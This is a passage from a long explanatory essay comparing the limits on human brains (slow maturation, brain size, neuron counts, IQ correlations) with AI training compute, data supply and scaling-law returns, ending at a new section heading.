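Human neurons also mature slowly when they have all the food they need. Iwata and colleagues (2023) grew human and mouse neurons in the laboratory and tracked their mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy. Young neurons of both species had few mitochondria, which were fragmented and produced little energy. The mitochondria then multiplied and grew as the neurons matured, but more slowly in the human cells (Quanta Magazine, 2023). When the team stimulated the mitochondria of human neurons, the cells matured weeks ahead of schedule. *Old enough to be a model?*, a review of brain cells grown from stem cells, reports that human neurons also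 develop more slowly than those of chimpanzees and bonobos, and that they still develop slowly after researchers transplant them into a mouse's brain.

The pace therefore seems to depend on the cell's own chemistry, which researchers can already alter. Natural selection could probably have altered it too, so slow maturation looks less like a hard limit than the signal speed of a thin nerve fibre does. If evolution could have produced brains that mature faster and didn't, either faster maturation would have caused some other harm or slow maturation was useful.

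### Time to learn

In a slow childhood, parents have to feed each child for longer, and more children die before they can have children themselves. Late rewiring of the brain may also be a risk. *Molecules, Mechanisms, and Disorders of Self-Domestication* links it to schizophrenia, which usually begins in late adolescence or the twenties, but also suggests that the same long period of change gave humans more time to acquire skills.

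Experiments on one gene suggest that speeding up neurons' development does harm. In 2024 Ben Vermaercke and colleagues, working with the group that did the mitochondria study, disabled one copy of the gene SYNGAP1 in human neurons and transplanted the neurons into mice. The neurons' synapses developed much faster than usual. People born with one faulty copy of this gene usually have an intellectual disability. The gene has other functions, so the faster development may not cause the disability, but the result doesn't support the idea that faster-developing neurons would have made people more intelligent.

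The extra years of growing up may give foragers time to learn difficult skills. Jeremy Koster and colleagues (2020) analysed records of about 1,800 hunters in 40 places and found that skill peaked between the ages of 30 and 35, well after men reach full strength. *A model for brain life history evolution* tests mathematically whether such skills could favour a large brain that develops slowly. The simulated people use skill to get food from nature and never learn from one another. Selection favoured larger brains when small gains in skill brought much more food, when finding food was hard and when skills took a lot of energy to maintain. The model produced human-like stages of childhood and adolescence and an adult brain of ancient human size. This shows that the need to learn difficult skills could have been enough to produce a long childhood, but not that it was the actual cause.

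Evidence from chimpanzees weakens the case that slow maturation explains the whole difference between them and humans. The number of synapses peaks in early infancy in macaque monkeys and in mid-childhood in humans. Bianchi, Stimpson and colleagues (2014), in *In the Light of Evolution*, found a similar delay in chimpanzees, whose synapses also multiply well into the juvenile years and whose prefrontal neurons mature later than those that handle the senses and movement. Much of the delay must therefore have existed before the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Some stages still last longer in humans, who continue insulating their cortical fibres with myelin into their twenties, whereas chimpanzees finish at about sexual maturity.

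Time probably did limit humans, though in a different way from the pelvis or the food supply. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined studies of more than 600,000 people and concluded that each extra year of schooling raises IQ scores by one to five points, so most people leave school before they have learned all they could. But a child who matured in five years would have only five years of experience to learn from. Maturing faster wouldn't give people more experience per year, which is what they lack.

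Long training also shortens an expert's career. A surgeon or physicist often finishes training at about 30 and works for another 35 years. The economist Benjamin Jones found that Nobel laureates and famous inventors did their greatest work about six years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning, and he attributes much of the delay to longer training. Some abilities are already fading by the time training ends. In tests of tens of thousands of people, Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine (2015) found that speed at simple mental tasks peaks in the late teens, although vocabulary keeps growing into people's sixties.

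### Words heard and tokens read

Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 chips. The training used 31 million hours of processor time, which works out to about 80 days on that many chips. In that time the model processed roughly 15 trillion tokens.

A child hears and reads far less language. Jill Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) made all-day recordings of 329 American families with young children and counted about 12,300 words a day from nearby adults. At that rate a person hears 90 million words in 20 years. Reading for an hour a day from the age of eight adds about 60 million, bringing the total to 150 million words, or 200 million tokens. The model was trained on 75,000 times as much. A person reading silently at the usual speed, day and night, would need about 90,000 years to read its training text.

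Children learn from more than words. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calculated in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the optic nerves, 50 times the volume of text in a language model's training set. But most of what the eye sends is nearly the same from one moment to the next, and people who are blind from birth learn to speak, reason and do mathematics without sight. Vision may help a child learn about the physical world, but it can't be the main reason that children need so few words.

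### Computation in a lifetime

Carlsmith's central estimate for matching the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, also gives a figure for a lifetime of learning. A billion seconds is about 32 years, so

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 38 times the estimate for a human lifetime. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 lifetimes. That is one of the largest published figures for a training run. These ratios assume the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If it does 10¹⁷, Grok 4's training equals only five lifetimes, and if it does 10¹³, it equals 50,000.

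At peak speed, a one-gigawatt site with B200 chips would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 13 minutes. A person could not compress 32 years of learning into 13 minutes, because people learn in sequence, as models partly do. Training can still put one system through many lifetimes' worth of computation in a few months, which is impossible for a brain.

Grok 4 is not reliably as capable as a person across ordinary office work, let alone 500 times as capable. It has read far more than anybody, so some of the extra computation went into breadth. Much of the rest made up for inefficient learning. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues (2023) tested a language model with 176 billion parameters on trivia questions. It got about 25% right when around ten documents in its training data were relevant, and more than 55% when about 10,000 were. People often need to come across a fact only once to learn it. In a 1978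 experiment by Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett, an adult asked three- and four-year-olds to fetch "the chromium tray, not the blue one". After hearing the invented colour word once or twice, many of the children still remembered something about it a week later.

Driving is another example. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by AI Futures Project, which forecasts rapid AI progress, says that some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel. Twenty hours at 30 miles an hour is 600 miles. Waymo, a self-driving car company, announced in 2025 that its cars had driven 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel, after years of testing with safety drivers and in simulation. Not all of those miles went into training, but the difference is still enormous.

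### What evolution had already learned

A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours has already spent 16 years seeing, moving and riding in cars, and a comparison with AI training should count those years. It may also have to count the half-billion years in which natural selection shaped animal brains. A foal can walk within hours of birth, so it can't have learned how by trial and error. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 that the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP. If that computation counts as human training, AI models are trained with a tiny fraction of what humans needed.

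The genome is too small for evolution to have passed on much detailed knowledge. It has about three billion base pairs, which store two bits each, so it holds 750 megabytes at most. Storing the strengths of 100 trillion synapses at 4.7 bits each, the figure measured in rats, would take about 59 terabytes, nearly 80,000 times as much. Evolution must have supplied mainly a layout, instincts and rules for learning, while experience set most of the synapse strengths. AI engineers supply something similar when they choose a network's design and training procedure. On this view, a training run should still be compared with a lifetime, and evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP with the work of inventing the method.

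In its reply, the AI Futures Project expects learning efficiency to improve along with everything else, and finds no reason why improvement should stop at the human level. People differ widely in how many examples they need. The record so far supports the expectation that efficiency will improve. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a 500-fold reduction would take nine halvings, or six years. Training a model as good as Grok 4 would then take one lifetime's computation, although the model would still lack things that a person learns in a lifetime.

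### Whether human brains are too big for their data

Cannell argues that the human brain is already too large for the data that one lifetime supplies. He relies on a 2022 DeepMind finding that, for a fixed amount of training compute, language models perform best when trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. By this standard, a brain with 100 trillion synapses would need 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, or two million every second for 32 years. He adds that whales and elephants, which have plenty of room for a larger skull, ended up with neuron and synapse counts of the same order as ours. If he is right, humans would have gained little from the larger brains that wider hips or more food might have allowed.

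The rule of 20 tokens concerns transformers, the kind of network used in most language models, and it may not carry over to brains. Nobody knows how many tokens a second of seeing is worth, either. But even at 1,000 tokens a second, a lifetime would supply enough data for a network of only 50 billion parameters, 1/2,000 of the number of synapses in the brain, so uncertainty about the token rate alone doesn't overturn Cannell's conclusion.

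The more serious difficulty is that the rule tells a developer how to divide a budget between a bigger network and more text, but an animal can't trade a smaller brain for more experience. A bigger network usually learns more from the same data, though the gains shrink as it grows. *Limits to Learning*, a forum essay that credits the difference between people and chimpanzees to data rather than brains, makes this point in explaining why human brains grew. A brain that looks wasteful by the standards of an AI company may be a sensible response to scarce experience. Cannell's argument is good evidence that human brains were past the point where adding size was the most efficient way to improve them, but weak evidence that more size would have added nothing.

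### How far software could go

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress, uses these comparisons to estimate how much better training software could become. It takes 10²⁴ FLOP as the human lifetime figure and assumes that GPT-6 would need 10²⁹, which would make the model 100,000 times, or five factors of ten, less efficient than a person. It then adds an estimate by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, also of Forethought, that software could pass the brain by another four to ten factors of ten. They reason that people spend little of their lives studying, much of what they study is poor material, brains have too little data for their size and evolution did not optimise for the best possible design. The total is 9 to 15 factors of ten, with a midpoint of 12.

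The starting point of 10²⁹ FLOP was too high. A one-gigawatt site running at peak speed would need two and a half years to perform that many operations, so OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, almost certainly used far less. With Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP as the starting point, the gap to human efficiency is about 2.7 factors of ten, and the total falls to between 7 and 13. This does not change the room above the human level, which is what matters for how far AI could exceed people.

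The estimate for that room rests on little evidence. Davidson and Houlden made it in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. In the discussion of the paper, Davidson explains that they asked various people how much efficiency could improve beyond the brain and then had others review the guesses. He accepts that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range they used, which is already wide. An improvement of four factors of ten would mean learning what a person learns in a lifetime with about 28 hours of the brain's computation, and ten would mean doing it with a tenth of a second's worth, which is hard to believe.

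The unit also does not distinguish computation from data. A better training method can reduce the arithmetic per token without reducing the number of tokens needed. Falling training costs therefore do not by themselves show that models are getting closer to learning from as little data as the child who remembers "chromium".

### Learning after release

People learn on the job, and much of an expert's value comes from that learning. The parameters of the leading commercial models of 2026 are still fixed after release, so users benefit from further training only when the developer releases a new version.

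Models can learn without changing their parameters, because each new token depends on everything earlier in the conversation. A model that reads an invented word and its definition can use the word correctly straight away. *Limits to Learning* compares this with the quick adjustments that a brain makes on top of what it has already learned. The learning lasts only while the text stays in the model's input. Several companies sell models that can take in a million tokens at once, which a person would need about 52 hours to read silently. A new employee works more hours than that by the end of the second week. To get past this limit, developers have models write notes and look them up later. This works well for facts and project histories, but less well for judgement that a person can't write down either.

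Updating the parameters during use is harder, because a network trained on new material tends to lose some of what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Some narrow products manage it anyway. The company behind the code editor Cursor reported in 2025 that it was using users' reactions to retrain the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, and releasing new versions several times a day. This model had one task and a clear signal, since users either accepted a suggestion or didn't. Updating a general assistant this way would require identifying which conversations taught it something true, and its developer would have to check that each update left it safe to use.

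If developers solve these problems, a deployed model could gain experience faster than any person. AI Futures Project estimates that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day. At 1,000 tokens each, 300 million conversations a day would produce as much text in 50 days as Llama 3.1 was trained on, although ChatGPT would have written much of it and many users would object to training on it.

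### Data as AI's own limit

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the public text written by people amounts to about 300 trillion tokens after adjusting for quality and repetition. That is 20 times what Llama 3.1 was trained on. They expected developers to use up all of it between 2026 and 2032 if training sets kept growing at the same rate. By contrast, a person's reading is limited by time rather than by the supply of text.

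Developers have responded by generating data. A program can set a model mathematical problems, check the answers and reinforce the reasoning that led to correct ones, without any new human text. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 how much a model could gain from such practice, and other developers now train in similar ways. An earlier example is AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, which took days to surpass the skill humans had developed over centuries of playing the board game go.

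*Limits to Learning* treats go as an exception, much as Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess, because self-play can supply as many games as needed. The essay asks readers whether they would rather have an IQ of 200 or early access to every research paper of the next 50 years, on the assumption that they will choose the papers. That choice shows less than it seems to, because somebody had to think of the experiments in those papers, and a better thinker would have needed fewer of them. In *But won’t we run out of data*, another page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that AI techniques could still stop improving.

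The shortage will be more severe in some fields than in others. Answers in mathematics and programming are easy to check, so developers can produce unlimited practice problems. Feedback in medicine, management and politics is slow and ambiguous, so a model has to learn more from each example it has or wait for new ones from the real world.

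## What a larger brain or a larger model gains

Freeing a mind from the limits of the pelvis, the food supply, slow nerves and a short childhood makes it more capable only if the added resources improve its thinking. They do in both brains and AI models, but each further improvement tends to require several times the resources, and changes of design often achieve more. The key quantity is the returns to size, meaning how much capability a brain or model gains when it grows without changing its basic design.

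### Why larger brains must have been worth their cost

Yudkowsky infers the returns to brain size from how evolution divides up the body's energy. The body can use a unit of ATP in the brain or elsewhere, such as in the immune system. If an extra unit produced more surviving offspring in one than in the other, natural selection would shift energy there until the gains were about equal. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If more thinking wouldn't help the animal, for example because it already outwits the deer it hunts, the brain should shrink and leave the energy to other organs. The brain should grow only if more tissue improves thinking and better thinking leads to more descendants.

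Human ancestors' brains grew, so by this reasoning both conditions held for much of the past few million years. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, for example, people may spend more on lighting than before because each hour of light costs less.

The argument depends on better algorithms having driven the growth. More food could also have driven it by supplying the energy for extra brain tissue, even if the algorithms had stayed the same, and humans do use more energy than other apes. The growth still suggests that extra tissue was beneficial, but the size of the benefit is unknown. Size and design also changed together, so fossils can't be used to estimate what a larger brain of the old design would have gained.

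Yudkowsky argues against the claim that every equal gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware by noting that the evolution from australopithecines to *Homo sapiens* did not take a hundredfold increase in brain size, even with millions of years of improvement in algorithms. This bound is loose. The logarithmic curve assumed earlier also fits the record, because human evolution included only about one 3.5-fold increase in brain size. On that curve, the large hardware requirements would appear at the next steps, which no primate has taken.

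Size and design also make each other more valuable. Yudkowsky notes that a company worth $10 million should not pay $1 million to make all its processes 1% better, but a company worth $1 billion should. Similarly, a better algorithm helps more in a larger brain, and most improvements to reasoning would give an animal with a spider-sized brain too little advantage to spread. Capability may therefore behave more like a product of size and design than a sum. If so, the share of the chimpanzee-human gap that came from size depends on whether one imagines undoing the change in size or the change in design.

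### Neurons in apes, elephants and whales

Humans have about 86 billion neurons, gorillas an estimated 33 billion and chimpanzees 28 billion, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* Gorillas have nearly a fifth more neurons than chimpanzees but are not clearly more intelligent. Differences of that size between species apparently matter less than other factors, unless existing tests are too crude to detect their effect.

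In most mammals, neurons get larger and more spread out as the cortex gains more of them. In primates they stay densely packed, so a large primate cortex holds far more neurons than a cortex of the same size in a cow or an elephant. The human brain follows the primate pattern. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* found that it has the mass expected for its number of neurons and the expected ratio of cortical neurons to others, and that it stands out for its total number of neurons. This somewhat supports the idea that humans are scaled-up apes. But a count of cells doesn't show how they connect or what they learn, so it can't contradict Yudkowsky's view that most of the difference between humans and apes lies in algorithms.

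Elephants have more neurons than humans but do not appear to be more capable. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human number. Of these, 97.5% were in the cerebellum, which the researchers think may reflect the animal's specialised senses and movements. Its cortex held 5.6 billion, against about 16 billion in a human. If capability depends on the number of neurons in the cortex, elephants should be less capable than humans.

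Whether whales also fit depends on a dispute over counting methods. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* gives the long-finned pilot whale an average of 37.2 billion neurons in its neocortex, the main part of the cortex. That is almost twice the human figure obtained by the same method, stereology, which estimates the total from cell counts in samples of thin slices. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, instead dissolved the right half of a minke whale's brain and counted the cell nuclei in the liquid. Doubling the count for both halves gave 3.2 billion cortical neurons, where an earlier stereological study had found 12.8 billion. They put whales' cortical neuron numbers on a par with those of macaques, baboons and elephants, and below those of great apes.

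The minke result comes from a single animal, and the team includes Herculano-Houzel, who helped invent the dissolving method and has long argued that the number of cortical neurons is the best predictor of intelligence. Counts of the human cortex also disagree. *The uniqueness of the human brain* describes three studies, which between them used both methods and found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. A twofold error is too small to explain the gap between whale counts of 3 billion and 37 billion, so at least one of those counts must be badly wrong. If the pilot whale figure is right, an animal with twice our cortical neurons has produced no technology, so neuron numbers alone are not enough to produce it.

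Even then, whales would be a poor test. They have no hands for making tools, and they cannot light fires underwater. Their brains may also have grown for reasons other than thinking. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues describe one hypothesis, that whale brains grew as the oceans cooled, to withstand heat loss to the water. If that is right, brain growth is weaker evidence that more thinking helps an animal than the energy-budget argument implies, because brain tissue can be useful for other reasons.

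Behavioural tests offer a more direct comparison. Researchers tested 41 primate species on remembering where food was hidden, and *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* found that species with larger brains did better. Studies of carnivores opening puzzle boxes and of dog breeds holding back an impulse found similar results. Yet *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* calls the link between brain size and cognition "highly controversial" after decades of research, and *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* considers the evidence on neuron counts ambiguous even in primates. Species also differ in eyesight, diet and temperament, so brain size is never the only difference between them.

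The nearest thing to an experiment on returns to brain size in animals is a guppy breeding study. In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for large or small brains, and within a few generations the lines differed by about 9% in brain size. Large-brained females were better at learning to tell different numbers of symbols apart, but they had smaller guts and fewer young. Yudkowsky's argument requires this combination of a gain from a small increase in brain size and a loss in offspring. In laboratory mice, attempts to find a link between neuron number and ability have failed.

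### Brain volume and test scores in people

The measured correlation between brain size and intelligence in humans has weakened as samples have grown. A correlation of 0 means two quantities are unrelated, and 1 means one determines the other exactly. The first study to use brain scans, published in 1991, found 0.51 in 40 college students. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2019) reports that pooled estimates then fell from 0.37 to 0.29 to 0.24 as more data came in. The estimates fell partly because small studies are more likely to be published when they find a strong effect.

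Nave's team fixed their method in advance and analysed 13,608 people in UK Biobank, allowing for age, sex, height and ancestry. Brain volume had a correlation of 0.19 with intelligence scores and accounted for about 2% of the differences in them. An extra 100 cubic centimetres went with scores 0.14 standard deviations higher, or about 2 IQ points, and with 0.4 more years of schooling. There was no significant link between brain volume and reaction time.

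The test they used has 13 questions and a two-minute limit, and *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* cites earlier doubts about whether it measures reasoning ability on its own. A noisy test lowers the measured correlation, and correcting for the noise raises the estimate to about 0.25. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* describes a larger UK Biobank analysis that found 0.276. Pooling only the studies that used the best intelligence tests on healthy adults gives 0.39. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined results from more than 26,000 people and confirmed that the correlation is positive, although its size depends on how researchers analyse the data. A few samples show no clear link, including men in two of the groups studied in *Sexual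 dimorphism in the relationship between brain complexity, volume and general intelligence*.

Brain size and intelligence could be correlated because richer families have better-fed children with both larger brains and better schools. Comparing siblings removes most of this influence of family background. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) reports that the sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher on intelligence tests, with a correlation of 0.18 in a sample of 1,022 people. The correlation was 0.19 in a second sample of 2,698 people, measured by head circumference. Earlier sibling studies, each with fewer than 100 participants, had missed the correlation.

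Genetic data support the same conclusion. If larger brains cause higher scores, gene variants that enlarge the brain should also raise scores, but many variants that raise scores should not affect brain size, because brains can improve in other ways. In a test described by Lee and Morris (2025), all 24 of the variants most strongly linked to brain volume affected intelligence in the same direction. Of the 243 variants most strongly linked to intelligence, only 62% affected brain volume in the same direction, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The first pattern has weakened as larger studies have found more variants, and Lee and Morris suspect that volume is a proxy for the real cause, perhaps the number of neurons in certain regions.

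Brain size therefore probably does affect human intelligence slightly. Judging by the 62% figure, most of the difference in intelligence between people comes from something other than brain size. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about von Neumann, whose scientific output was far more than twice the average but whose brain was evidently not twice the average size.

### Extrapolating to a doubled brain

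The correlation can be turned into a forecast. IQ tests are scaled to a standard deviation of 15 points, so if r is the correlation, the expected gain from a larger brain is

gain in IQ = r × 15 × (added volume / standard deviation of volume).

*Sex-related variability of white matter tracts in the whole HCP cohort* gives an average brain volume of 1,290 cubic centimetres in men, with a standard deviation of 102, so doubling the average volume adds 12.6 standard deviations. If the correlation between brain volume and IQ is 0.19, the gain is 36 points. That would give an average person an IQ of 136, which about one person in 120 reaches. With the highest pooled estimate of the correlation, 0.39, the gain is 74 points and the IQ would be 174, which on paper about one person in 2.4 million reaches. The figures for women are almost the same.

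The formula can fail even within the range of ordinary brain sizes. The average man's brain in this sample is 162 cubic centimetres, or one and a half standard deviations, larger than the average woman's, so the formula predicts that men should score about 4.5 points higher. Nave's team found only very small differences between the sexes on their tests, and suggested that other features, such as women's thicker cortex, may make up for the difference in volume.

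The formula also fails for much smaller brains. It predicts that shrinking the average man's brain to 400 cubic centimetres, the size of a chimpanzee's, would lower his IQ by 25 points to 75. Most people with that score hold conversations and many hold jobs, but no chimpanzee has learned to speak in sentences. Either the loss gets much steeper at small sizes, or most of what separates chimpanzees from humans has nothing to do with volume. Fossils give some support to the second explanation. *Homo floresiensis*, a human relative about a metre tall that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until roughly 50,000 years ago, had a brain of about 420 cubic centimetres, yet excavators have found its remains with stone tools more advanced than any that wild chimpanzees make.

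Apart from these failures, 12.6 standard deviations is far outside the data, which include very few people more than three from the average. The relationship Nave's team found already looked weaker, or absent, at the largest and smallest volumes. The formula also leaves out the longer delays and extra wiring that a doubled brain would have. IQ points are not equal steps of ability either. A score gives a person's rank in the population, so 174 has no defined meaning for a kind of mind that the population does not contain.

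People have nonetheless drawn conclusions from this kind of extrapolation. In the comments on an Econlib (2013) post by the economist Bryan Caplan, a commenter named Carl argued that human intelligence varies with the number of neurons, and that ten times as many neurons would be far beyond the range of observed variation. The formula gives a brain of that size an IQ of about 420, which is meaningless. His more modest conclusion, that the limit on intelligence lies somewhere above the best existing humans, still holds, because it requires only that the gains from more neurons do not stop exactly where the human range ends.

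### Scaling laws

AI developers can build the same design at many sizes and compare the results, which biologists can't do with brains. They usually measure a language model's error, or loss, as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large sample of text. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained many models and found that the error fell smoothly as they added parameters, data or compute. The error fell in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, so each tenfold increase in compute cut it by about 11%. Halving the error would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute.

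Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the picture in 2022, in the study behind the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Their formula for the error is

error = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. E, which they estimated at 1.69, is the error that no amount of scaling removes, because nobody can predict exactly which word a writer will choose. The formula implied that developers had been making models too large for their data. The team's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and outperformed a DeepMind model with 280 billion that had used about the same compute on far less text.

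With Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives an error of about 1.94, of which 0.25 is removable. A thousand times more compute, split evenly between 32 times the parameters and 32 times the text, reduces the removable part to about 0.09. The typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token then rises from 14% to 17%, with a ceiling of 18%. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI refitted the formula to Hoffmann's data and got the same kind of curve, with somewhat different constants and a removable error that falls faster.

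An improvement from 14% to 17% for a thousandfold increase in compute may matter more than it seems, depending on how errors add up. Suppose a task has 100 steps, a model fails each one 2% of the time, and a single failure spoils the whole task. The model then succeeds 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). If its failure rate per step shrinks in proportion to the removable error, a thousandfold increase in compute cuts that rate to 0.7%, and the model succeeds 49% of the time. Nobody has established that the failure rate and the removable error shrink together, but the example shows how a slow, smooth change in error could turn a model that usually fails into a useful one.

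Sudden gains can also result from how answers are scored. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed abilities, such as adding multi-digit numbers, that small models lacked and large ones seemed to acquire abruptly. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps vanished when graders gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. A jump in the score may therefore not reflect a sudden change inside the model, though the gain is still real for a user who needs the whole sum to be right.

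Meta's Llama 3.1 is a rare public example of one design at three sizes, all trained on about the same 15 trillion tokens. On a set of competition mathematics problems called MATH, Meta reported these scores:

| Parameters | Increase in size | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | | 51.9% |
| 70 billion | 8.8 times | 68.0% |
| 405 billion | 5.8 times | 73.8% |

The first increase in size added 16 points and the second less than 6. Even allowing for the smaller multiple and the difficulty of gaining points near the top of a test, the second increase added about half as many points as the first for the same multiplication in size. Meta used the largest model to help refine the smaller ones, which narrows the gaps between them. Still, this is the closest case to a brain that grows while its owner's lifetime of experience stays the same, and the returns were positive but shrinking.

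### What the newest models gained, and from what

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, relying mainly on greater size to improve on GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 scored 71% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against GPT-4o's 54%, and 37% against 9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. But o3-mini, a much smaller model released weeks earlier, scored 87% on the same AIME. OpenAI had trained o3-mini by reinforcement learning, rewarding reasoning that led to correct answers, and the model wrote out long chains of reasoning before replying.

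GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and scored 86% on GPQA and 95% on the 2025 AIME. It cost a sixtieth as much as GPT-4.5 per token read and a fifteenth as much per token written. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5. Within six months, a change in how developers trained and ran their models had brought larger gains than a large increase in scale. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's opinion that better software usually brings larger gains than more hardware, though reinforcement learning also uses a great deal of hardware.

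A model can also gain accuracy by reasoning longer about each problem. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it reported an average score of 74% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the score to 83%. Choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring program raised it to 93%, so a thousand times as much computing at run time removed about three quarters of the mistakes.

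Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to improve performance. From OpenAI's published charts, he estimated that ten times as much of this training gave about the same improvement as letting a model reason three times as long. At that rate, matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in reasoning takes 10,000 times as much training. Developers started with little of this training, so the early increases took little compute. Ord expects progress to slow once it takes up most of a developer's compute.

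The broadest measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, had shown no slowdown by September 2026. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists scores of 125.8 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 142.3 for o1 and 150 for GPT-5. Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 167. According to another Epoch page from that month, the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024.

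When scores rise by a steady number of points while inputs multiply, the relationship is logarithmic. If training compute grew fourfold a year and software improvements cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 2.8 a year, the two rates cited earlier, then effective compute grew about elevenfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes 2.9 years and adds about 40 points, roughly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra.

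Outsiders cannot check the calculation's inputs because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the training compute of their leading 2026 models. The fourfold rate is therefore a guess for the latest of them, and nobody outside the companies can separate what size added from what better training added. The index's scale is also arbitrary. Epoch AI builds it from the difficulty of test questions, and a ten-point rise may not mean the same gain in usefulness at 160 as at 130.

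### Three return curves and a thousandfold increase

The evidence is consistent with three curves relating resources to capability. The first is the logarithmic curve already used, where multiplying resources by a given factor adds a fixed amount of capability. On a power law, it multiplies capability by a fixed factor, so each gain is larger than the one before. On a threshold curve, capability jumps at certain levels of resources and changes little in between.

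In Yudkowsky's account of the "intelligence fizzle," an AI that invests an amount of thinking w in improving itself gets back log(w). For w of a million, that is about 14 units, and reinvesting them on top of the million adds practically nothing. Logarithmic returns therefore stall a system that has only its own gains to reinvest, but they limit a system much less if its owners keep buying hardware.

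The threshold curve is consistent with either small or large gains. Yudkowsky notes that a chimpanzee cannot grasp the number thirty-seven, and no amount of extra time seems likely to change that. If humans have crossed the last such threshold, a thousandfold increase would bring speed and breadth but no new kind of thought. If others lie ahead, it might bring nothing for a long time and then a great deal. Yudkowsky finds it hard to believe that a species as young as ours is already 99% of the way over any threshold, or that we have passed them all. He also considers a threshold in hardware, where enough added computing power could make an AI's improvements to itself lead to further improvements, much as a pile of uranium bricks starts a chain reaction when it gets large enough. He sees almost no way to estimate how likely that is.

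In the same Econlib post, Caplan objects that self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off. One of his readers replied that they may still level off far above us. Both are right, but neither point helps to locate the limit.

The other two curves give estimates of the gain from a thousandfold increase in resources, measured in chimpanzee-human gaps. The calculation assigns a human mind a capability of 100 and a chimpanzee's 50, so the gap is 50. These numbers are arbitrary, and a different choice would change the results for the power law. Each curve is then determined by the share of the gap that a human mind would lose if its resources fell by a factor of 3.5 and its design stayed the same.

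| Share of the gap that comes from resources | Logarithmic curve | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 5.5 gaps | 89 gaps |
| Half | 2.8 gaps | 7.8 gaps |
| A tenth | 0.55 gaps | 0.65 gaps |

If resources account for the whole gap between chimpanzees and humans, the two curves give answers that differ sixteenfold. If resources account for a tenth of it, the curves nearly agree, and a system with a human design and a thousand times human resources gains an advantage a little more than half the size of that gap. At fourfold growth a year, AI developers could multiply training compute by a thousand in five years, if they had enough power and chips.

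The small brain of *Homo floresiensis* and the weak effect of brain volume on test scores among living people both suggest that the share of cognitive ability that comes from resources such as neurons is well below one. The evidence for a larger share is that the human brain looks like an ordinary primate brain with more neurons, and that human ancestors kept evolving larger brains despite the drawbacks. The share can't be determined until someone separates what an individual brain can work out for itself from what it learns from other people, and neither test scores nor neuron counts do that.

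## Whether bigger brains or shared knowledge made the human gap

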